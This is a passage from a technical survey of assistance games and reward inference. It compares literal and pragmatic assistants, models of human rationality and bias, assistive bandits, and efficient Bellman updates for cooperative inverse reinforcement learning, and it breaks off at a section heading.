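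Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person keep to the pavement. A literal assistant, which assumes a literal person, puts the probability that the grass is fine at

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

A pragmatic assistant assumes the person is pedagogic and puts it at about 0, because a teacher would have walked on the grass. This conclusion is too strong if the person wasn't teaching. If they were, the literal assistant still has a doubt that the person meant to remove.

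### Which mistake costs more

To put numbers on these mistakes, suppose the robot must now cross the park itself. Cutting across the grass earns 3 if it is allowed and loses 6 if it isn't, and the pavement earns 0. The robot can also ask first, at a cost of 0.5. If the person walked on the grass, both assistants cut across. If the person kept to the pavement, the pragmatic assistant does the same, while the literal assistant asks, because asking has an expected reward of 3 × 1/3 − 0.5 = 0.5. Averaged over the even prior, the four pairings earn:

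| Person | Assistant | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.25 |
| Literal | Literal | 1.125 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the pairings come in this order, possibly with ties, in every game where the two players share a reward. The proof compares each row with the one below it:

1. The pragmatic assistant is the best response to the pedagogic person, so the literal assistant can't do better with that person.
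2. The pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal assistant as the literal person does, because that is what the definition of teaching requires.
3. The literal assistant is the best response to the literal person, so the pragmatic assistant can't do better with that person.

The second step allows for poor teachers, as long as their teaching does no harm. The other two steps require an assistant that responds perfectly to its assumed model of the person.

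The ranking shows that the literal assistant does better in the worst case, but not that it does better on average. In the park, the literal assistant loses 0.25 when it uses the wrong model, and the pragmatic assistant loses 0.375, so the pragmatic assistant does better on average if more than 60% of people teach. The threshold could be much higher or lower in another game.

### Results with human teachers

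Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 online participants moved through small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point. One group just collected points. The other group was told that someone would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would also be paid for that learner's points. These teachers were more likely than the first group to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

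Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations to both assistants and measured how often each one identified the correct reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. The pragmatic assistant should have had the advantage with teachers, but it brought no measurable benefit. The literal assistant did slightly better with them, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic assistant did do better with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the real teachers must have behaved differently from the model.

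One way people depart from the pedagogic model is that they vary in how much they teach. The literal model better fit 89.7% of the participants who were only collecting points, but the pedagogic model better fit only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant would still have been ahead. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the pedagogic model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal assistant is less sensitive to these.

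A model that mixed literal and pedagogic choices at each step predicted the teachers' actions far better than either pure model, but using it made the pragmatic assistant no more accurate. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict people better and still be worse for inferring their goals.

In the example, three people have goal A and six have goal B. One of the A people and two of the B people take an ambiguous action, and everyone else takes an action that reveals their goal. An accurate model puts the probability of the ambiguous action at 1/3 under either goal. With an even prior, an assistant using this model can only guess when it sees that action, so it gives the three people's true goals a joint probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125. A second model wrongly puts the probability of the ambiguous action at 2/3 under goal B. The nine observed actions are only a quarter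 as likely under this model, but the joint probability of the three true goals rises to 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.148. Twice as many people have goal B as goal A, so the even prior is wrong, and the second model infers the goals better because its error offsets the error in the prior.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac reply that pragmatic reading makes an assistant more responsive to the person, and so gives the person more control, however accurate the assistant's model is. For example, the robot in the park might start with an 80% probability that the grass is fine, then see someone keep to the pavement. Literal reading lowers that probability only to two-thirds, while pragmatic reading lowers it to below half. This responsiveness helps people who know how the assistant will interpret them, but it can lead the assistant to the wrong conclusion if its user just happened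 to take the pavement.

### Noise and systematic error

A designer who assumes a literal person still has to choose β. In the earlier comparison of cup paths, an assistant that assumed β = 1 became 73% sure that the owner wanted the cup low. An assistant that assumed β = 3 would be 95% sure after the same answer. If the true β is 1, the owner gives the wrong answer 27% of the time, so the second assistant is badly overconfident.

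When the size of the rewards is also unknown, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because Boltzmann behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward. An assistant that assumes twice the true β infers rewards half their true size. It still ranks the options correctly, but it undervalues them against any fixed penalty, such as the 0.5 for asking in the park. In gridworld tests, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found it better to underestimate a person's rationality slightly than to overestimate it. With little data, the best results came from assuming a β below the true one.

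Noise averages out as the assistant sees more behaviour, but systematic errors don't. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both products properly will learn that they value flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot that is wrong about the person's options takes their choice as evidence for the opposite of what they want.

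How accurate the human model must be depends on the kind of error it makes. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. However, they designed these biases to be as harmful as possible. They also identified conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model's error. Improving the human model is worthwhile when those conditions hold.

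### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

Without further assumptions, an assistant cannot avoid choosing a model by learning the person's biases and preferences together, however much behaviour it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The assistant observes only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

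The person who keeps to the pavement could fit any of these descriptions:

| What the person wants | How they choose | What an assistant would do for them |
|---|---|---|
| To stay off the grass | They pick the best route | Keep to the pavement |
| To walk on the grass | They pick the worst route | Cross the grass |
| Nothing in particular | They follow a fixed habit | Anything |
| To do exactly what they are doing | They take the largest immediate reward | Copy them, mistakes included |

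More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the assistant knows exactly what the person would do in every state. This problem is more serious than the familiar ambiguities of IRL. Some of those, such as not knowing the scale of the reward, are harmless, and watching an optimal person in enough different environments resolves the others. Here, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

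When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The explanations in the last two rows of the table are among the shortest possible because they need little more than a description of the policy. Reversing the signs of a realistic reward and its planner, as in the second row, adds almost nothing to the program's length. A realistic account of a person has to include a great deal of detail about their biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what they will pay and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the results about the degenerate explanations, assuming a reasonable programming language, but argued only informally that a realistic account is longer.

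People nevertheless judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An assistant also needs such assumptions, and Boltzmann rationality with a positive β is one. It rules out the possibility that a person always picks the worst route, but it also leads the assistant to interpret any repeated mistake as a preference.

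A less restrictive assumption is that people plan sensibly apart from a few specified biases. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman inferred preferences together with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards that makes people abandon their own plans. Someone who walks past a good café to a worse one may prefer the second, think the first is closed, or have given in to temptation on the way. A few actions often fit several such explanations, but the method could still calculate how plausible each one was.

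Designers can also study people in tasks where the reward is known, such as the grids where participants earned two cents a point, and fit the planner to their behaviour. This assumes that people plan the same way when no one has set their goals. Asking people what they want also requires an assumption about behaviour, because an answer is behaviour too. To learn from it, the assistant has to assume that people usually say what they want.

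### People who are still learning what they like

All of these models assume that people know their own preferences. Someone trying out ways to arrange a desk doesn't know theirs yet, so their early choices are experiments. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help such a person. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, without knowing their average payouts. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm in each round, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. Only the person sees the payout. The benchmark for regret here is always pulling the best arm.

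A robot can easily help someone who already knows the best arm and only slips occasionally. It pulls whichever arm the person has suggested most often, and its total expected regret stays finite however long the game lasts. For two arms whose average payouts differ by 0.5, Chan and colleagues' formula limits the total regret to 1.25 if the person suggests the better arm 90% of the time, and to about 25 if they do so 60% of the time. Without such a person, any bandit strategy has regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds in some games.

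The same robot can fail badly with someone who is still learning what they like. Someone with a reliable usual café might try a new one, happen to get a poor meal and go back to the old one. The robot then infers that they prefer the old café and takes them there every time, so they never find out that the new one is better. Chan and colleagues proved that this can happen with a greedy learner, who always suggests the option with the best record so far. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A robot can prevent this by trying every option occasionally, but less often over time, and otherwise choosing the option the person suggests most often. The average regret per round then falls to zero, provided the person suggests the option with the best record more often than any other.

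A person who learns badly alone can be very easy to assist. For example, when payouts are either 0 or 1, a person might follow win-stay-lose-shift, repeating an arm after a win and switching at random after a loss. Alone, they never settle on the best arm. But the robot can infer from every suggestion whether the last pull won, so it can follow the optimal bandit strategy as if it had seen the payouts. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this pair had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without assistance. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect training of the robot. Across 12 simulated strategies, those whose first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm had lower regret when assisted (a correlation of −0.82).

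Chan and colleagues also trained each robot for one kind of person and tested it with the others. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance:

| How the person chooses | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes a mostly greedy learner | Robot assumes the person knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
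| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (in proportion to the chance that each arm is best) | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might be good) | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Modeling the person as already knowing the best arm left four of the five simulated learners worse off than having no robot. Modeling the person as a mostly greedy learner helped all but the near-optimal learner, which had little to gain. Chan and colleagues name the lack of realistic human strategies as a major limitation.

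A robot that only watches a learner faces stricter limits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) first assumes only that the person's average regret falls to zero. An observer can then identify the best action by assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one, but it can't reliably learn how good the alternatives are. Someone who always picks the first option may like only that one or like them all equally, and the difference matters once the first option is unavailable.

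If the person instead makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that gradually become accurate, an observer that knows β can recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, because how often the person keeps making mistakes depends on how much they value each option. With β = 1, for example, choosing one option 73% of the time and another 27% implies that the first is worth 1 more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't consider this model realistic either, because perfect Boltzmann choices would require a perfect estimate of every option's value.

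### Inferring biases during the interaction

Some assistants have to learn a person's biases while already helping them. For example, an architect designing a house for a new client has never solved that exact problem, so the assistant has no earlier behaviour to study. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant that mainly gives advice. In its model, the person first chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule, then switches to the assistant's suggestion with a probability that rises with the improvement they see in it. Their biases affect how they judge that improvement. The assistant keeps a joint belief about the person's reward and biases, which it updates whenever the person follows or ignores its advice. When it plans, it also considers how much the person's reaction would reveal about both.

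One test was planning day trips from 100 sights for 75 simulated people. About half of them had an anchoring bias and refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that didn't know about the bias could mistake a refusal for dislike of the sight. From 18 interactions onwards, people advised by De Peuter and Kaski's assistant had better trips than those helped by any method that made the choices for them. The assistant also did significantly better after 11 interactions than versions that assumed everyone had the bias or no one did.

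In the other test, simulated managers who tended to overestimate or underestimate demand decided how much of three products to make. They earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that observed a manager for ten steps, inferred the reward and biases, and then took over earned 165.6. One that took over with the true reward function earned 187.6, only slightly more than managers earned with advice.

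De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to people's ability to reject bad suggestions, because the assistant estimated the reward only slightly better than the other methods did. Being able to reject suggestions should make advice less sensitive to errors in the model of the person, but the experiments didn't test this, because the simulated people followed the choice model the assistant assumed and only their reward and bias parameters were unknown.

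*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) applies the idea to forgetfulness. Its simulated user looks at an object in one room and then must walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with a fixed probability. The user plans as well as possible given this weakness. With a 40% chance of forgetting, they look at the object for longer. At 70%, they sometimes turn back to check again, and at 100% they skip the room and guess. A Boltzmann model would treat the return trip as a random error or as a sign that the user likes the room.

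Zhu and colleagues' method infers the rate of forgetting by tracking many candidate rates and, for each one, many versions of what the user might currently remember. It gives more weight to the candidates that best explain the user's next step. The average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant using these estimates could do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. It rarely interrupted users with good memories, gave more reminders and directions to moderately forgetful ones, and relied on directions for those who would forget a reminder immediately. This assistant already knew the correct destination, so the experiment shows that it can learn a user's limitations quickly when it knows the goal and the kind of limitation. Learning both limitations and preferences is harder.

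### Choosing among the models

The choice between a literal and a pragmatic assistant depends on whether users know how the assistant interprets their actions. If the designer can tell them what each signal means, the pragmatic model has a good chance of being accurate. Otherwise, the literal model is the safer default. Its worst case is better, and in Milli and Dragan's data it did at least as well with people who were trying to teach. If the designer is unsure about β, a value that is slightly too low is safer than one that is slightly too high.

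A bias is worth modelling if knowing about it would change what the assistant does. For example, forgetfulness determines whether a reminder is useful, and if the person has an anchoring bias, the assistant can suggest nearby sights first and extend the route gradually. However, each bias added to the model gives the assistant another way to explain the same behaviour, so including every known bias could leave it unable to learn what the person wants. But Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that some biases make behaviour more informative about the reward, as long as the assistant models them correctly.

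If several models remain plausible, the designer can train an assistant for each and test it with simulated people who follow the other models, as Chan and colleagues did. Based on their table, the assistant trained for a mostly greedy learner would be a reasonable choice, although it is rarely the best for any particular person. The one trained for near-optimal learners would be a poor choice because it made all but one kind of person worse off.

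Tests with simulated people can show that an assistant is fragile, but they can't show which model fits real users. To find that out, designers need tasks in which they know what the participants want, for example because the participants earn money for particular outcomes. They should then compare the models by how accurately the assistant infers those goals and how much reward it earns. It isn't enough for a model to predict the participants' next action accurately, even if it was trained on large amounts of recorded human play.

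## Computing the best joint behaviour in small problems

After choosing a model of the person, the designer must compute what the assistant should do. If the person's policy is fixed, this means solving an assistance POMDP. If the person plans around the assistant, as a teacher does, each policy depends on the other, so the designer has to compute both together. The coordinator reduction makes this possible, but the number of lookup rules soon becomes too large. A cooking game with three actions per player and six possible recipes has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 joint actions, although the assistant has only 3 actions.

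*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, shows how to avoid searching through the lookup rules. The method works because the person in an assistance game knows both the state and θ.

### Working out the person's reply during planning

Value iteration, the standard exact method for POMDPs, builds conditional plans backwards from the last step. A conditional plan σ = (aᴿ, v) gives the assistant's next action aᴿ and, for each action aᴴ the person might take, the plan v(aᴴ) to follow afterwards. The algorithm stores each plan's value α_σ(s) in every hidden state s = (x, θ), where x is the part of the state that both players see. When it reaches the first step, it picks the plan with the highest average value under the assistant's initial belief.

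If the person follows a fixed policy π, the value of a plan is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_aᴴ π(aᴴ | s) Σ_s′ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′).

This calculation is called a Bellman update. In the full game there is no fixed π to put into it, because the person's choice depends on what the assistant plans to do next. Malik and colleagues replace π in three steps:

1. By the time the algorithm evaluates σ, it has already evaluated every plan that σ could lead to. It therefore knows how the assistant would respond to each of the person's actions, and what would follow.
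2. The person knows s exactly, so the value to them of an action is Q(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ_s′ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′). All the numbers on the right are already in memory.
3. A perfectly rational person takes the action with the highest Q, so the update becomes α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max_aᴴ Q(s, aᴴ, σ).

The second step would fail in most team problems. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a player in a general Dec-POMDP has to average over everything they are unsure about, whereas a fully informed player can read a plan's value directly from the stored α_σ.

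The reduction compares whole lookup rules. But once the assistant's plan is fixed, the rule's entry for one θ doesn't affect the reward under any other θ, so the algorithm can fill in each entry separately. With six recipes and three actions, it compares 6 × 3 = 18 values for each visible state instead of 729 rules. Taking the maximum for each entry never discards the person's best action, which is how Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal. They also prove that this reduces the computation in each step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|.

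### Sandwich or soup

In the main example, a person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes) and can't tell the assistant which. In each round, the person and the assistant each add one unit of an ingredient or nothing. They earn a reward of 1 if they make exactly the recipe the person wants and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are two rounds, and consider one possible plan for the assistant: make meat first, then make tomatoes if the person made tomatoes, and bread otherwise. If the person finishes the recipe whenever they can, their first move is worth:

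| The person's first move | If they want soup | If they want a sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |

The modified update takes the maximum of each column, so this plan is worth 1 whichever recipe the person wants. The reduction would have compared 4² = 16 lookup rules to reach the same answer.

In the solution that Malik and colleagues describe, the person makes tomatoes if they want soup and waits if they want a sandwich. The assistant infers from the wait that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have made tomatoes. A person cooking alone would have no reason to wait, but waiting does no harm here because two rounds give the players four turns and a sandwich needs only three units. Malik and colleagues say that adding an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the assistant, but in the table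 making bread does just as well, and the person makes bread in Hadfield-Menell's version of the example. The algorithm finds one of several equally good codes, and a real user would have to know which code it found.

A literal assistant expects the person to choose at random among the ingredients their recipe needs. If it makes meat and sees the person make bread, it calculates the probability that they want a sandwich as ½ / (½ + ⅓) = 0.6. If it then makes more bread but the person wanted soup, it ruins the soup.

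This game is so small that the assistant doesn't need to infer the person's preferences from their actions. It could make meat and then bread whatever the person did, and leave them to add two units of tomatoes or one of bread. The team gains because the person plans around the assistant, and the signal about the person's preferences is a by-product.

The assistant's inference matters more in an earlier cooking game, ChefWorld, which Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. Only the robot can purée tomatoes, and soup needs them puréed while salad needs them chopped. In one scenario, the person wants soup, but the robot at first believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and it switches to soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions never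 works out the recipe.

### People who make mistakes

To allow for mistakes, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over the person's possible choices:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_aᴴ π(aᴴ | Q) · Q(s, aᴴ, σ).

For a Boltzmann-rational person, π is proportional to exp(β·Q). The same update works for any model in which the probability of each action depends on the Q-values, such as one where the person usually takes the best action but chooses at random one time in a hundred. Such a person still teaches the assistant, because Q includes the assistant's response.

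Fisac and colleagues had already combined a Boltzmann person with a pragmatic robot, but in their method the person's choices depend on how the robot will update its belief, and that update depends on how the person chooses. At every step, the algorithm has to find a choice rule and a belief update that are consistent with each other. Malik and colleagues avoid this circular dependence because the robot's plans in their method respond directly to the person's actions, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute a belief along the way.

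The results in ChefWorld show how much noise such signals can survive. With four recipes and no initial idea which one the person wanted, the two approaches produced the right dish this often:

| The person's β | Literal person and robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 the person errs so often that teaching hardly helps, but at β = 5 the noisy teacher does better than a literal person who never errs.

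The optimality proof of Malik and colleagues assumes that the person always takes the highest-value action. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, improving the assistant's response to a bad action can lower the expected reward, because the person then takes that action more often. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 0 and β = 1. The expected reward is 9.9995. If the assistant finds a follow-up that raises the second action's value to 5, the expected reward falls to 9.967. An algorithm that discards follow-up plans because they look worse on their own may therefore miss the best overall plan.

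### Speed and approximate solvers

Malik and colleagues timed both versions of value iteration on cooking games with two ingredients, which give each player three actions:

| Recipes | Joint actions in the reduction | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.071 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.111 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.158 seconds |
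| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.219 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.307 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster, although the theorem gives only a factor of 27 per step. The speedup probably compounds, because a step that produces fewer plans leaves fewer for the next step to combine.

Adding ingredients increases computation time more than adding recipes. With three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, while the standard one hadn't finished after two hours. Each ingredient gives both players another action, and the assistant's plan needs a branch for each action the person might take. From N stored plans, one step can build 3 × N³ new ones if the players have three actions each and 4 × N⁴ if they have four, and the modified update doesn't reduce this growth.

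For larger games, Malik and colleagues put their update into two approximate solvers. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) keeps only the plans that are best for a sample of beliefs. The adapted version calculates the person's Q-values from those stored plans, and its error is at most

(R_max − R_min) · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest distance between a belief that could arise and the nearest one in the sample. This is a weak guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, the limit is 400ε, so the sample has to be extremely dense before the formula says anything useful about a game worth at most 1. The solver did much better in practice. Given an hour of computing, both versions found the best possible value, 0.9025, with three or four ingredients. With five, ordinary PBVI found a plan worth 0, while the adapted version still reached 0.9025 with seven.

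The other solver, partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), explores a tree of possible futures by simulating them at random. In each simulation, the adapted version draws a θ from the assistant's belief. The simulated person then chooses actions using running estimates of each action's value to someone with that θ. With enough exploration, these estimates converge to the true values. After 30,000 simulations of games with two recipes and six or seven ingredients, only the adapted version had found a solution. With four recipes and four ingredients, it averaged 0.63, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP and 0.51 for a solver designed for teams whose members see each other's actions. Those averages varied by as much as ±0.22, so the adapted version's lead is less certain there.

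One of the cooking games had about 10¹⁰ states, mostly because of the visible quantities of food, while the number of possible recipes stayed small. In a second test, a person and a Mars rover collected rocks on a 5 × 5 grid, and the method slowed down quickly as they were allowed more steps per turn. With two steps each, the adapted solver needed up to two hours. The other two solvers ran out of memory whenever the rover could take more than one step.

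### Does the gain come from the person or the assistant?

With three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right recipe, while a literal person and assistant failed in up to half of the games. This comparison changes both players at once. To separate their contributions, Malik and colleagues paired each kind of simulated person with each kind of assistant in a game with four recipes. The table gives the share of games in which they made the right one:

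| Simulated person | Pragmatic assistant, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic assistant, expects noise | Literal assistant, expects no mistakes | Literal assistant, expects noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the gain came from the person's behaviour. Pedagogic people nearly always got the right dish, even from a literal assistant, provided it didn't expect noise. Literal people did badly with every assistant, and a pragmatic assistant usually did about as well for them as a literal one. A follow-up with ten kinds of simulated person, some of them irrationally biased towards waiting, showed the same pattern. This is a problem for designers, who can program the assistant but not the person.

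Hadfield-Menell suggests that a mismatch does so little damage here because a pedagogic person still has to cook, so their actions are mostly sensible ones that a literal assistant can also understand. When signals only convey information, as the person's suggestions do in some bandit problems, two players with different codes can do arbitrarily badly.

It is less clear whether real people teach in such games. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot with 12 participants, ten of them men and ten with a technical background. Each cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal, in two-step games with two to five recipes, where the robot moved first. The researchers told participants which robot was which, describing the pragmatic one as a "student" that expected to be taught and the literal one as an "observer".

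Over all the games, the pragmatic robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was significantly better only in games with five recipes, and each participant played only one of those with each robot. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot, though the labels may have influenced them. Many said they behaved the same way with both robots, and one chose ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible".

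The pilot result is more encouraging than Milli and Dragan's data, in which pragmatic reading brought no measurable benefit with human teachers. Participants knew what the robot expected and could watch it respond. But the games were very short, and Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

### What a literal assistant cannot learn from one action

Exact planning remains infeasible for large games. Even approximate solutions to general Dec-POMDPs are hard to compute in the worst case, as *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) notes. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the best equilibrium can be hard to compute even when the players share a reward.

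In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac therefore looked for games in which the assistant can skip this planning because a single action reveals θ. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing four blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. The first two blocks, one on top of the other, belong to both shapes. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1.

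The person moves next. If they are literal and want the low shape, they have to place their block at the side. If they want the tall shape, either position is right, and they choose each half the time. Let b be the assistant's prior probability that they want the low shape. When a literal assistant sees a block at the side, its belief rises to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

A prior of 0.2 therefore rises only to 0.33. The assistant still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it completes that shape by placing the last block on top. The person can't prevent this by placing their own block on top, because the assistant would take that as proof that they want the tall shape and add the missing block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person has no move that leads to the low shape.

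The formula assumes a person who never errs, so a more careful person can't raise this limit. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, writes that it holds "no matter how rational the human is". More generally, suppose an action is one of k best moves for the true goal and one of m for the only alternative. The belief in the true goal can then rise to at most m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)). If the two goals have the same best moves, the belief doesn't change.

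### One round of pragmatic reasoning

Lazarski and Fisac's solution has the robot reason through four levels, with H standing for the human and R for the robot:

- H0 is a literal person, who acts as if working alone.
- R1 is a literal assistant, which reads actions as H0's. It usually gives the best reply but sometimes errs, following the Boltzmann rule.
- H2 is a pedagogic person, who predicts R1's reply to each move and chooses accordingly.
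- R3 is a pragmatic assistant, which reads actions as H2's and gives the best reply.

Only R3 acts in the real world. The other three are part of its calculation. With a prior of 0.2 for the low shape and β = 1 for R1, H2 faces these choices:

| The person places a block | Chance that R1 replies at the side | Expected reward for the low shape | Expected reward for the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
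| At the side | 34% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

H2 therefore places the block at the side to get the low shape and on top to get the tall one. R3 accounts for this, so a block at the side makes it certain that the person wants the low shape, and it completes that shape. The code is the same for every prior strictly between 0 and 1, so the person doesn't need to know the assistant's prior.

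R1's occasional errors are essential here because they give H2 a reason to prefer the more useful move. If R1 always gave its best reply, someone who wanted the low shape would earn 0 from either move and someone who wanted the tall shape would earn 2 from either, so H2 would have no reason to prefer one. The literal person and a literal assistant that never errs are already best responses to each other, even though they earn 1.6 on average and could earn 2. Hadfield-Menell had proved that assistance games can have inferior equilibria like this one.

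R3's certainty also depends on the person responding to small differences in reward. For the choices in the table, a block at the side raises R3's belief in the low shape from 0.2 to 0.31 if the person's β is 1, 0.71 if it is 5 and 0.95 if it is 10. At β = 1, R3 would still build the wrong shape. A more accurate R1 makes this problem worse. If R1's β is 10 instead of 1, the difference between H2's two moves shrinks to about 0.0025 for either shape, and only an extremely careful person would act on it.

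The example is a weak test of inference. When the person is assumed to make no mistakes, R3 places its block at the side whatever it sees, because both shapes need another block there. An assistant that ignored the person and always used the side would do equally well. It would be like Shah's robot, which makes the crust that every pie needs and leaves the person to decide the rest. The literal assistant fails because it acts on a guess when it could have done the part that suits both shapes. If the person isn't teaching, R3's policy earns 1.2 on average, compared with 1.6 for the literal assistant, because half of those who want the tall shape place their block at the side and end up with the low one.

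### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fisac turn this reasoning into an algorithm called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response. For a given state and belief, it goes through the following steps:

1. For each action the person could take, compute R1's belief and the probability of each reply.
2. For each goal, find the actions that are best for H2.
3. If any action is best for more than one goal, stop and report failure.
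4. If any of these actions, followed by the best reply, would earn less than the team could have earned had the assistant known the goal, stop and report failure.
5. Otherwise, return the list of actions with the goal that each one signals.

The assistant then looks up the person's action in the list and behaves as if it knew the goal. Once the designer has solved the ordinary planning problem for each known goal, the remaining running time is proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|. Ten goals and twelve actions per player give 1,440 combinations.

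A game that passes both checks is action-separable at that state and belief. Lazarski and Fisac prove that H2 and R3 are then an optimal pair for the whole game, however long it lasts, in the limit where neither makes mistakes. This holds because the person's first action reveals the goal without losing any reward, so the pair gets as much reward as a team whose players both knew θ from the start, and no pair can get more.

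Few large games will pass both checks. Every goal needs at least one action of its own, so a person with three possible actions can signal at most three goals. Placing one block can't distinguish among the 10⁴⁰⁰ buildings in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game. The paperclip game fails the other check, because a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to show that their preference is weak. When several goals share a best action, that action could still narrow down which goal the person has, but the algorithm can't use this partial information. Lazarski and Fisac leave a multi-step version to later work.

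Lazarski and Fisac call the resulting assistant corrigible because the person can steer it to any goal in Θ, whatever the assistant believed beforehand. Someone who wants a shape outside Θ has no way to signal it. Lazarski and Fisac do not analyse moves that fit neither shape, such as placing a block far from the others, but they suggest that an assistant seeing one would typically lose confidence and do nothing.

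## Training an assistant by deep reinforcement learning in large problems

Planning methods that consider goals one at a time fail when there are too many to list. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so their assistant uses a neural network both to guess what the person wants and to plan. They compared eight models of the person for training the assistant, then tested it with human players.

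### The building game

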